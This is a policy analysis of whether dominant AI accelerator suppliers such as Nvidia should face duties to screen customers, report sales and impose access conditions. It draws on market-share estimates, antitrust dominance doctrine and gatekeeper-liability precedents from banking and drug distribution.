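# Dominant AI chip suppliers and safety obligations: screening, reporting and conditional access

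## The AI chip supply chain and the three duties proposed

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. A handful of companies design most of them. The biggest seller is Nvidia, a Californian company that reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026. Nearly everyone who wants to build a powerful AI system needs chips from one of these companies, so some AI policy researchers want to give the companies safety obligations. A supplier might have to check who its customers are, tell a government what it sold and where the chips went, or sell only to buyers who accept certain conditions.

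A supplier here is a company that designs accelerators and sells or otherwise provides them to others. The term excludes the factories, server makers, resellers and cloud companies that also handle a chip on its way to the user. What a supplier could usefully check or report depends on how much it knows about a chip after the sale, which varies with the route the chip takes.

### One accelerator's route from design to use

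Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory that makes them. According to *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), chip design takes thousands of engineers several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A new generation of accelerators typically appears every one or two years.

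The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names two, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Nvidia buys memory separately from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package the product. These companies know Nvidia well but have no particular reason to know who will use the chip. A contract manufacturer may have the chip on its premises without owning it. Often the chip has no final user yet, because manufacturing takes so long that Nvidia builds stock ahead of demand.

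In its filing for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) distinguishes direct customers, who buy from the company, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. The direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI developers. Ownership passes with each sale, so a server maker owns the accelerator while building it into a server, and a reseller owns the server until someone buys it. Each knows the next buyer, who may be the final user or another middleman.

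Nvidia's accounts give a sense of how much the chip designer knows at this point. The company sorts its revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be different. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, brought in $27.0 billion of the $96.2 billion total that quarter. In *Segment Information*, a note to its results for the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. So Nvidia can trace its sales past the first buyer, at least in bulk, though an estimated percentage falls far short of a list of end customers' names and addresses.

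Nvidia works much more closely with its largest users. Its engineers help cloud companies and AI developers plan and tune their systems before they buy. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The campus will house only Nvidia's computing hardware, under 20-year leases to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Nvidia has also promised to rent capacity from selected AI cloud companies that buy its products, and these commitments totaled $36 billion by late July. In cases like these, the supplier knows who the buyer is and often which building will house the hardware, and it continues to do business with the buyer long after the buyer takes ownership.

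The last company to own the chip is often a cloud provider, which rents out computing power but keeps the chips. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and smaller specialists include CoreWeave. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a cloud provider can learn about an AI developer who rents from it. The provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running, which is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one and to calculate how much computation the customer has used. It cannot see what data went into the training, or which safety tests the developer ran, unless the customer gives it access to its code and data. A chip designer learns none of this from a sale alone, which is one reason people disagree about whether safety duties belong with the designer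 or the cloud provider.

Not every accelerator takes this route. Some AI developers buy chips and run them in their own data centres, so the owner and the user are the same company. Nvidia sells merchant chips, which outsiders can buy. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design in-house chips, mainly for their own data centres. Jackson and Hogg found in late 2025 that outsiders could typically use these in-house chips only by renting them through the designer's own cloud. A company that rents out its own chips is both supplier and cloud provider, and it knows its customers without having to ask a reseller.

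### Why regulators look to computing power

The argument behind the proposed duties comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. They name three technical ingredients of an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them easier to govern.

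Large collections of chips are hard to hide. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which would draw more than 25 megawatts of electricity before counting cooling and networking. That now looks small beside the Ohio campus, where leases cover about 4,250 megawatts. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them from the network. While one developer is using a chip's capacity, another cannot use it. Chips can also be counted and measured, so a regulator can write a rule in terms of their number, speed or memory, which would not work for something like a research team's talent.

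The fourth property is that few companies make AI chips. At the time of the paper, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands knew how to build. Policy writers call a stage like this a chokepoint because nearly all users depend on it and few firms control it. Unlike the first three properties, which come from the physical nature of the hardware, this concentration depends on the market, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it could change.

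They argue that these properties could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce whatever rules exist. They want small-scale computing left alone, note that some specialised models could be dangerous without much computing power, and disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable. One limit that matters especially for chip suppliers is that finding a data centre, or even knowing exactly how many accelerators it holds, does not reveal which models are running inside.

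### The three duties

**Customer screening** means checking who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Banks have long had to do this to prevent money laundering, and their term for it, "know your customer" or KYC, is now used for chips too. A supplier with a screening duty might, for example, have to find out who owns a new company before shipping it a thousand accelerators. Nvidia already has some of the staff for this in its trade-compliance team, which will now answer to a new export-control committee, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*.

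Under a **reporting duty**, a company must tell a government about sales, the location of chips, suspected diversion or large computing clusters. Diversion is the movement of a chip from its declared buyer or place to one that the law does not allow. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required the owners of large clusters to report the location and total computing power of each one to the US government. The company that sold the chips could have the same duty. An international chip registry, an option that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would need information from sellers, buyers or both.

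**Conditional access** goes further: the supplier may sell only to buyers who meet certain conditions and keep meeting them. Nvidia told its shareholders that in February 2026 the US government licensed it to ship small numbers of H200 accelerators to specific customers in China, provided that each chip was first inspected in the United States. The government set that condition, but a supplier could also write conditions into its own contracts. These could cover the buyer's conduct as well as the goods, for instance by requiring a developer to run safety tests before it trains a larger model.

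The duties partly depend on one another. A supplier that has not screened its customers has little useful information to report, and nobody can enforce a lasting condition without a later check on the buyer.

### Two aims, and two invented orders

Supporters of these duties have two reasons. One is to keep accelerators out of certain countries, above all China, and this is already an aim of US export controls. The other is to make sure accelerators are used safely wherever they are.

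*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second aim. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would stop anyone, in any country, from training an AI system with more than a certain amount of computation. The tools are familiar: checks on buyers, a global registry, chain-of-custody records for each chip, licences and export controls. Its example limits are 10^25 operations for a single training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster's capacity. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would reach the training limit in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

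Two invented orders show how far the aims can come apart.

- **Order A.** An American AI developer wants 50,000 accelerators for its data centre in Texas. It will buy them in finished servers from a Taiwanese server maker, own them outright and use them to train its own models.
- **Order B.** A cloud provider in Malaysia, founded a year ago, wants 5,000 accelerators. It will buy them through a reseller and rent out the computing power to customers, most of whom it has not yet signed up.

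Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of an H100. (Accelerators on sale in 2026 are several times faster.) Order A then has a capacity of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the example limit for a cluster, and could reach 10^25 operations in a little over two days. Order B has a tenth of that capacity and would need about 23 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so both would take longer, but even the smaller order could probably pass the 10^25 limit within a few months. By Sastry and colleagues' figures for H100 systems, Order A would draw about 64 megawatts and Order B a little over 6, which is much easier to overlook.

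For someone who wants to keep chips out of China, Order A is hardly a concern, because an American company is putting the chips in an American building. Order B is more worrying because the servers could leave Malaysia, or a customer in a restricted country could rent them remotely. For someone worried about dangerous training runs, Order A deserves at least as much attention as Order B, because it is ten times the size and the buyer intends to train models with it. Screening might keep every chip out of China without making training runs in Texas any safer, so evidence that a duty works for one of these aims is only weak evidence that it works for the other.

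### The case for supplier duties in four premises

Supporters of these duties tend to begin with concentration, but it cannot carry the argument alone. A company could sell every accelerator in the world and still not know what its customers do with them, while a reseller with a tiny share of the market may have met the buyer and walked through the data centre. Spelled out, the case needs four premises:

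1. **Supply is concentrated.** So few companies supply accelerators that a buyer whom they refuse, or who refuses to answer their questions, will struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere.
2. **A supplier can see or control something that matters to safety.** It might know the identity of the buyer, the location of the chips or the size of the cluster, or it might have a hold over the buyer through future deliveries and technical support.
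3. **The law can impose the duty coherently.** Some legal doctrines point the other way. Competition law sometimes obliges a dominant company to deal with its rivals, and telephone companies must serve all comers, so lawmakers would have to fit a duty to screen and refuse customers alongside rules of that sort.
4. **The gain exceeds the losses to competition and evasion.** Compliance costs may weigh more heavily on new chip companies than on Nvidia, and a supplier with a legal reason to turn buyers away may also use it for commercial ends. Some buyers will get their chips by other routes, and each one who does so reduces the gain in safety while the honest buyers go on bearing the cost.

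## How concentrated AI chip supply is, and what dominance means

The case for supplier duties rests on the claim that buyers the suppliers turn away will struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere. Nvidia's market share is one way to check this, but figures published in the second half of 2026 ranged from about 60% to 95% because they counted different chips.

The market-research firm Futurum put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) at 95% and AMD's at about 4.5%, according to 郑 (2026), *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. GPUs are one type of accelerator, so these figures exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) gave Nvidia about 90% of the accelerator market in August. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths.

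### Shares by spending and by computing power

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each supplier ships and how much buyers pay for it. To compare different chips, its *AI Chip Sales* converts them into "H100 equivalents" by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. For merchant chips, the cost is what customers pay. For a TPU, it is what Google pays Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders it from TSMC.

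The quarterly table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* has complete figures on both measures for July to September 2025, but its Amazon numbers are too high. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the estimate for all Trainium2 chips was cut in March 2026 from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed its volumes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now places about 650,000 of those chips in the second half of 2025, and the table below assumes that half of the 650,000 arrived by the end of September. The last column uses figures for October to December 2025 from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

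| Supplier | Spending, Jul–Sep 2025 | Share of spending | H100 equivalents, Jul–Sep 2025 | Share of computing power | Share of computing power, Oct–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $39.5bn | 78.7% | 2,373,000 | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| Google | $3.6bn | 7.1% | 796,000 | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Amazon | $1.3bn | 2.6% | 219,000 | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| AMD | $2.1bn | 4.1% | 203,000 | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Huawei | $3.8bn | 7.5% | 132,000 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
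| **HHI** | | **6,330** | | **4,600** | **4,820** |

The bottom row is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration calculated by summing the squares of the percentage shares. A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and one with five equal sellers scores 5 × 20² = 2,000. Under the US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. For computing power in the third quarter of 2025, the sum is 63.7² + 21.4² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.5², or about 4,600. Nvidia alone accounts for nearly 4,100 of that.

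Supply is highly concentrated whether measured by spending or by computing power, but the concentration index is about 1,700 points higher by spending. Nearly all of the gap comes from in-house chips. Without Google and Amazon, the index is about 7,690 by spending and 7,760 by computing power.

Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU v7, chips of the same period, provide about as much computing power as 2.5 and 2.3 H100s respectively. Epoch AI estimates that the B200 costs around $6,400 to make and the TPU around $5,000. But Nvidia's customers pay about $37,000 for a B200, while Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU. Across the whole quarter, an H100's worth of computing power cost Nvidia's customers about $16,600 and Google about $4,500. Google's figure excludes the wages of its own chip designers, whereas Nvidia has to recover its design costs in the price. Even so, much of Nvidia's revenue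 lead comes from higher prices rather than more computing power. Spending is therefore a better measure of Nvidia's commercial power, while computing power better indicates who could equip a large training run.

These figures are estimates, and most of Epoch AI's ranges run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. If Google's output that quarter were at the top of its range, Nvidia's share of computing power would fall to about 60%. Epoch AI also leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

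More recent figures are less complete but suggest that shares had changed little by autumn 2026. Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue covers August to October. For roughly the same three months, Broadcom expected $21.7 billion from AI chips, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). Both totals include networking equipment, and Broadcom's includes chips for customers other than Google. AMD's data-centre business, which also sells ordinary server processors, had brought in $6.7 billion in an earlier quarter. Nvidia accounts for 79% of the three companies' combined total, almost exactly its share of spending a year before.

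Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, from about 800,000 chips. That is 2.5 times the figure for a year earlier. Total sales of AI computing power have also been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to the same author's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total kept to that trend, Google's share was still a little over a fifth.

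### What the law counts as dominance

American and European law both allow a company to be dominant but restrict what a dominant company may do, so courts first have to decide whether a company is dominant.

The US legal term for dominance is monopoly power. The Supreme Court defined it in 1956, in a case against the chemical company du Pont, as the power to control prices or exclude competition. Direct proof of this power is rare, so courts usually infer it from a high market share and barriers that keep rivals out. There is no fixed market share threshold. In a 1945 judgment against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little.

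A company's market share depends on how the court defines the market. Du Pont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, but it won its case because the Supreme Court included waxed paper, foil and other wrappings in the market. Cellophane made up less than a fifth of that larger market. Whether the court counts in-house production can matter just as much. The Alcoa judges had such different percentages to choose from partly because Alcoa turned much of its metal into its own products, and the lower court had left that metal out.

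A court that looked only at data-centre GPUs would start from an Nvidia share of about 95%. For merchant accelerators of all kinds, Epoch AI's 2025 figures give about 87%. Either share would support an inference of monopoly power. If the court also counted in-house chips and measured share by computing power, the figure would be 60 to 65%, which is in the range Judge Hand considered doubtful.

European law sets a lower bar. The EU's Court of Justice describes dominance as economic strength that lets a company act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. In *AKZO* (1991), the court held that a 50% market share is itself evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. Nvidia's share is above 50% on every measure given here, so it would have to persuade the court that its share overstates its power.

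*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) attributes $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion to "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, and that Google held the most at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPU chips. Because Nvidia depends on a few customers who can make chips themselves, it has less freedom than its market share implies.

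Profit margins, by contrast, suggest that Nvidia has power over price. Huxiu puts Nvidia's margin at 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. This isn't proof, because chip designers need high margins to pay for years of engineering. Epoch AI thinks Broadcom earns a margin of around 60% on TPUs, even though Google is hardly a captive customer.

### What keeps rivals out

The best-known barrier is software. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers use a GPU for general calculation. Nearly two decades of tools and libraries depend on it, and programmers must convert that code before it will run on another company's chip. A US appeals court described a similar pattern in 2001, when it upheld a finding that Microsoft had monopoly power in operating systems for personal computers. Programmers wrote for Windows because so many people used it, and their programs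 gave people more reason to choose it.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted citations of AI chips in open research papers and found that Nvidia's chips still dominate. Citations of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, both from a low base. Citations of Google's TPUs fell by 7%. These counts probably reflect chip use at universities better than at the big AI companies, which publish less and have engineers to convert their code for other chips. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, ties Anthropic to Nvidia much less tightly than it ties a university laboratory. Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs in 2025 and uses them mainly for training, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm.

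Networking is another barrier. Training a large model splits the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. Nvidia sells the cables and switches as well as the chips. Its most popular product in 2025 was a complete rack of 72 linked GPUs, and networking made up 18% of its data-centre revenue in one quarter that year. A competitor therefore needs a whole working system to match Nvidia. AMD began shipping its first such system, Helios, only in the second half of 2026.

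A company with a good design also has to get it made. Advanced accelerators need space on TSMC's newest production lines, high-bandwidth memory made of stacked chips, and advanced packaging to join the processor to that memory. Jackson and Hogg say that demand often exceeds supply in AI infrastructure markets. Nvidia has secured production capacity through its long relationship with TSMC, Huxiu reports, and replaces its designs almost every year, so a newcomer that has to wait for capacity may be a generation behind when its chips arrive. Limited capacity may constrain even Google. An analyst cited in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) suggests that it might have to use Intel's factories to meet its goals.

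CUDA protects Nvidia in particular, while scarce manufacturing capacity protects any company that has already reserved some, including Google. Chip design could therefore stay concentrated in a few companies even if Nvidia lost its lead.

### Chokepoints without a dominant seller

A chokepoint need not have a dominant seller, although people often call Nvidia both a monopoly and a chokepoint. If Nvidia's three memory suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, each had a third of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 3,333, but none of them would be near the 50% share at which *AKZO* presumes dominance. They might compete fiercely on price, but a designer refused by all three still couldn't build a leading accelerator. Nvidia could also keep 95% of the data-centre GPU market and stop being a chokepoint if anyone it turned away could buy TPUs.

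Some stages of chip production are more concentrated than chip design. ASML is the only supplier of advanced lithography machines, so that stage has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 10,000, the maximum. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so when a customer switches from Nvidia to Google, TSMC usually still makes the chips.

These companies can tell a government a good deal about quantities. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI notes that this fits well with the 1.4 million total Amazon later disclosed. But such records show only how many chips each designer will receive, not who will use them. ASML knows even less, since its machines run for years and print chips for many designers. A government could sensibly start with TSMC to count accelerators,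 but it would have to look further down the supply chain to check on the buyers.

Google designs its TPUs, but Broadcom orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. A law that put duties on "the supplier" would have to specify whether it meant Google or Broadcom.

### What loosened Nvidia's position in 2026, and what did not

The biggest change was that in-house chips went on sale. According to SemiAnalysis, the TPU v7 (Ironwood) is the first generation that Google has sold outright to outside customers as well as rented through its cloud. About 400,000 of the million or more TPUs in Anthropic's 2025 commitment were direct purchases. SemiAnalysis also found that Ironwood offered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300.

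More buyers followed in October 2026. Within two days, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that week that roughly $400 billion of its spending commitments were tied to TPUs. By 9 November, Google reported nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities. Amazon has also begun selling its chips to outsiders, though apparently on a smaller scale. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors in September that its TPU sales were twice the AI chip sales of its closest rival among the hyperscalers, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

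AMD gained ground too. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, and Meta, OpenAI and Oracle are customers for Helios. In November, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. 郑 reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 11% between 9 and 12 November, while AMD's rose by 30% in four trading days. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* found that smaller rivals had been winning over customers even before the resignation, and predicted that it would reinforce the shift. However, share prices reflect investors' expectations, and Nvidia's deliveries for the next few quarters depend on orders and factory space it already has.

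The hyperscalers that design their own chips still spent $60 billion on Nvidia's in a single quarter. According to *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026), Nvidia was also extending its lead from training into inference, the running of finished models. Specialised chips have their best chance in inference because the work is more predictable. Colette Kress, the Nvidia finance chief who became interim chief executive on 12 November, has argued that there is a huge market beyond the hyperscalers, among customers with no interest in custom chips. She has an obvious reason to say so, but the other $47.5 billion of that quarter's revenue came from such customers and from AI developers.

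The two invented orders show how easily a buyer refused by Nvidia could find chips elsewhere. Order A, the American developer's 50,000 accelerators, would have taken 44% of the roughly 114,000 that AMD shipped in the third quarter of 2025. Switching to Google might be easier in late 2026, when 50,000 chips would be about 6% of a quarter's TPUs, but the developer would be competing for them with Anthropic and OpenAI. Order B, the Malaysian cloud provider's 5,000, would have taken 4% of AMD's shipments in the same 2025 quarter. Concentration gives suppliers strong leverage over very large buyers but less over small ones, who can make do with leftover supply. That leverage is therefore better suited to a policy aimed at the largest training runs than to one aimed at smuggling, where small orders matter.

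### How long a rule for one dominant seller would fit

The analyst Shilov cites thinks Google could build more accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells. Parekh reproduces an analyst's estimate of $138 billion in sales of Google's TPUs that year, only about a third of Nvidia's current annualised data-centre revenue. These forecasts could both be right, because TPUs have been so much cheaper than Nvidia's chips. If they are, Nvidia will still be the dominant seller by revenue in 2028 but may no longer make the most accelerators.

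Nvidia's majority of computing power is more fragile. If it had three-fifths of the total in the third quarter of 2026, it shipped about 5.6 million H100 equivalents, compared with Google's 2 million. For Google to catch up in two years, its annual growth factor would have to be about 1.7 times Nvidia's. Google fell far short of that over the past year as a whole, though it doubled its shipments in the latest quarter. Nvidia's share could fall below half well before Google caught up, particularly if AMD and Amazon were growing too.

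A duty that applied only to "the dominant supplier" would therefore probably fit the market for merchant chips until at least 2028, but it would already miss around two-fifths of total AI computing power. The missing share includes TPUs that Google sells to the same developers who buy from Nvidia, so a developer who disliked Nvidia's questions could buy from Google instead. A duty on every designer above a certain volume would remain suitable for longer. The table's four American companies supplied about 96% of the computing power it covers, and that share does not change when customers move from Nvidia to Google, though it would fall if supply spread among newcomers. Huxiu cites a Jon Peddie Research count of about 150 companies developing AI chips, but they too have to find a factory with spare capacity.

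## When a supplier can be made to police its customers

A law on AI chips could single out Nvidia or cover every designer above a certain volume. Either way, it would penalise one company for failing to prevent wrongdoing by another. The law doesn't usually do this. Someone who sells a van does not go to prison because the buyer used it in a robbery. But lawmakers do make exceptions for banks, accountants and drug wholesalers, among others, which legal scholars call gatekeepers.

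The standard account comes from Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*. A gatekeeper in this sense is a private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by declining to sign false accounts. Kraakman argued that the law should make gatekeepers liable only under four conditions:

1. The wrong is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers do not deter enough of them.
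2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can prevent the wrong reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for help elsewhere.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at an acceptable cost.

Market share is not on the list and matters only indirectly, because a wrongdoer in a concentrated market has fewer suppliers to turn to.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to convince a sceptical policymaker that a gatekeeper duty is justified. Its supporters have to show that the duty, added to penalties on the wrongdoers themselves, deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Tuch also points out that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. Nvidia depends in this way on its biggest customers, the large cloud companies.

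### Banks and drug distributors

People who propose customer screening for chips usually cite banks as the model. Since 1970, American banks have had to keep records that help investigators trace criminal money. Since the 1990s they have filed a "suspicious activity report" when a transaction looks like a possible crime, and since 2003 they have had to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account.

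Banks meet Kraakman's conditions fairly well. Money launderers hide behind shell companies and often live abroad, so direct penalties don't reach many of them. A bank earns fees on dirty money as well as clean, so it has little commercial reason to ask questions. It can see the payments and close the account. The cost is high, but banks can evidently bear it, since American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

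It is less clear how much crime this prevents. Tuch says the anti-money-laundering rules have proven effective, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized only about 0.2% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Seizures are a poor measure of deterrence, since nobody can count the people who gave up laundering money. The banks' experience is good evidence that a law can make companies check their customers and report on them, but much weaker evidence that the reports prevent crime.

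Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to extend the bank model to lawyers and investment banks. A gatekeeper would have to report a mere suspicion to a regulator and would then gain immunity from later lawsuits. The low threshold makes it harder for a company to avoid its duty by not looking too closely. The immunity is more of a problem. Broad immunity gives a company little reason to keep checking after it has filed its report, but if the immunity is narrow, the report may be used against the company as proof that it had noticed the warning signs. The same problem would arise if a chip supplier reported a doubtful reseller and then shipped the order anyway.

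Drug distributors are a closer match for chip suppliers because they sell a countable physical product. Since the early 1970s, US regulations have required them to run a system that spots suspicious orders of controlled drugs such as opioids. Suspicious orders are those that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart from the buyer's normal pattern. Distributors must report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A distributor knows who the pharmacy is, where it is and how many pills it has bought from that distributor.

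The duty still failed badly. According to the US Justice Department, one McKesson warehouse in Colorado filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. McKesson paid $150 million in 2017 to settle the government's claims about its reporting. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen handled most of the country's drug distribution, so regulators could cover most of the market by overseeing three companies. The duty failed because the companies earned revenue from each order and, for years, faced little risk of a serious penalty.

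Each distributor also saw only its own shipments, so a pharmacy could buy from several without looking unusual to any of them. The 2022 settlement, in which the three companies agreed to pay up to $21 billion over their part in the opioid crisis, also required them to fund an independent clearinghouse to combine their data. Tuch suggests something similar for corporate fraud, arguing that gatekeepers working on the same deal may not suspect anything until they pool what they know.

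Neither duty depends on dominance. A small-town bank has to identify its customers just as JPMorgan does. Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio distributor far smaller than McKesson, lost its DEA registration in 2015 over suspicious orders, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. If the law had exempted small companies, launderers and corrupt pharmacies would have used those companies instead. The law imposes the duty because a company stands between a wrongdoer and something the wrongdoer needs, and a small company can be in that position too.

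### What dominance adds

A gatekeeper duty is cheaper to supervise when there are few suppliers. A regulator could send inspectors to the four American companies that supply almost all the computing power in Epoch AI's figures, whereas the United States has thousands of banks to supervise.

A supplier's dominance can also make the duty more effective, which is the best reply to the argument so far. Under Kraakman's conditions, a gatekeeper must be able to prevent the wrong even if the wrongdoer looks elsewhere. A sole supplier can do this because a buyer it refuses has nowhere else to get the chips, whereas a buyer refused by one of many sellers can soon find another.

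Screening could stop many more bad buyers when there is one seller than when there are several. Suppose each seller has an 80% chance of spotting a bad buyer. With one seller, 20% of bad buyers get chips. With five sellers that decide independently, a bad buyer who tries them all fails only if all five refuse. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so 67% get chips. Real checks would not be independent, because a crude shell company would fail everywhere and a clever one might fool every seller. The true gap would therefore be smaller, though it could still be large.

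But sellers can get much the same benefit without a dominant supplier. If all five agree to turn away any buyer that one of them has refused, the bad buyer has only one chance, and the success rate drops back to 20%. Competitors who agree not to serve a customer risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need legal protection. For this reason, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government publish guidance on what cloud companies may tell one another.

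The same arithmetic applies to honest buyers who are wrongly refused. If each seller wrongly refuses 2% of honest buyers, hardly any would be refused by all of five independent sellers, but with a single seller that 2% would have nowhere else to buy. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) studied laws that make companies inspect and punish the firms they deal with, and warned that a badly designed scheme gives the enforcing company broad, unaccountable authority. A dominant supplier would therefore need a better appeals process than a small one.

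The calculation's most important assumption is that a seller can spot 80% of bad buyers. Dominance makes a supplier's refusal more effective, but if the supplier can't tell bad buyers from legitimate ones, all the bad ones get through, even when it is the only seller.

### What each company can see and stop

Besides chip designers, the obvious candidates for a gatekeeper duty are cloud providers and AI developers. The table compares what each of the three can see and stop in the ordinary course of business. Google and Amazon do all three jobs, so they would have the abilities listed for all three when they train models on their own chips.

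| | Chip designer | Cloud provider | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The direct customer and many large end users, but seldom a cloud provider's tenants | Every account holder, though not always the real owner behind the account | The account holders who use its models through its own service |
| **Quantity** | Number and type of chips sold | Chips rented and for how long, and so the total computation | Its own total, across every provider it uses |
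| **Location** | Usually the delivery address, and the country for some newer chips | The building | Its own buildings, or the region where it rents |
| **Workload** | Very little | Probably whether the customer is training a large model or running one | Everything |
| **Model behaviour** | Nothing | Nothing, unless the customer gives it access | Test results and records of use |
| **What it can stop** | Future deliveries, support and software updates | Current and future use of its machines | A training run, a release, or a user's access to its service |

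On almost every row of the table, the chip designer is in the weakest position to police its customers. Nvidia has written software that can report which country some of its newer chips are in, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the software cannot disable a chip. The cloud provider, by contrast, already meters its customers' usage for billing and can cut them off in the middle of a job.

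A formula from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) shows where the difference lies. A cloud provider can calculate how much computation a customer has used by multiplying four numbers:

computation = peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer who rents 50,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, uses about 5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach). If all of that went into training one model, it would be about five times the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The cloud provider knows or can estimate the number of chips, their peak speed, the rental period and the utilisation. The chip designer knows only the number of chips and their peak speed, so it can calculate a maximum of about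 1.3 × 10^26 operations for the month but can't tell how much of that the customer used, if any.

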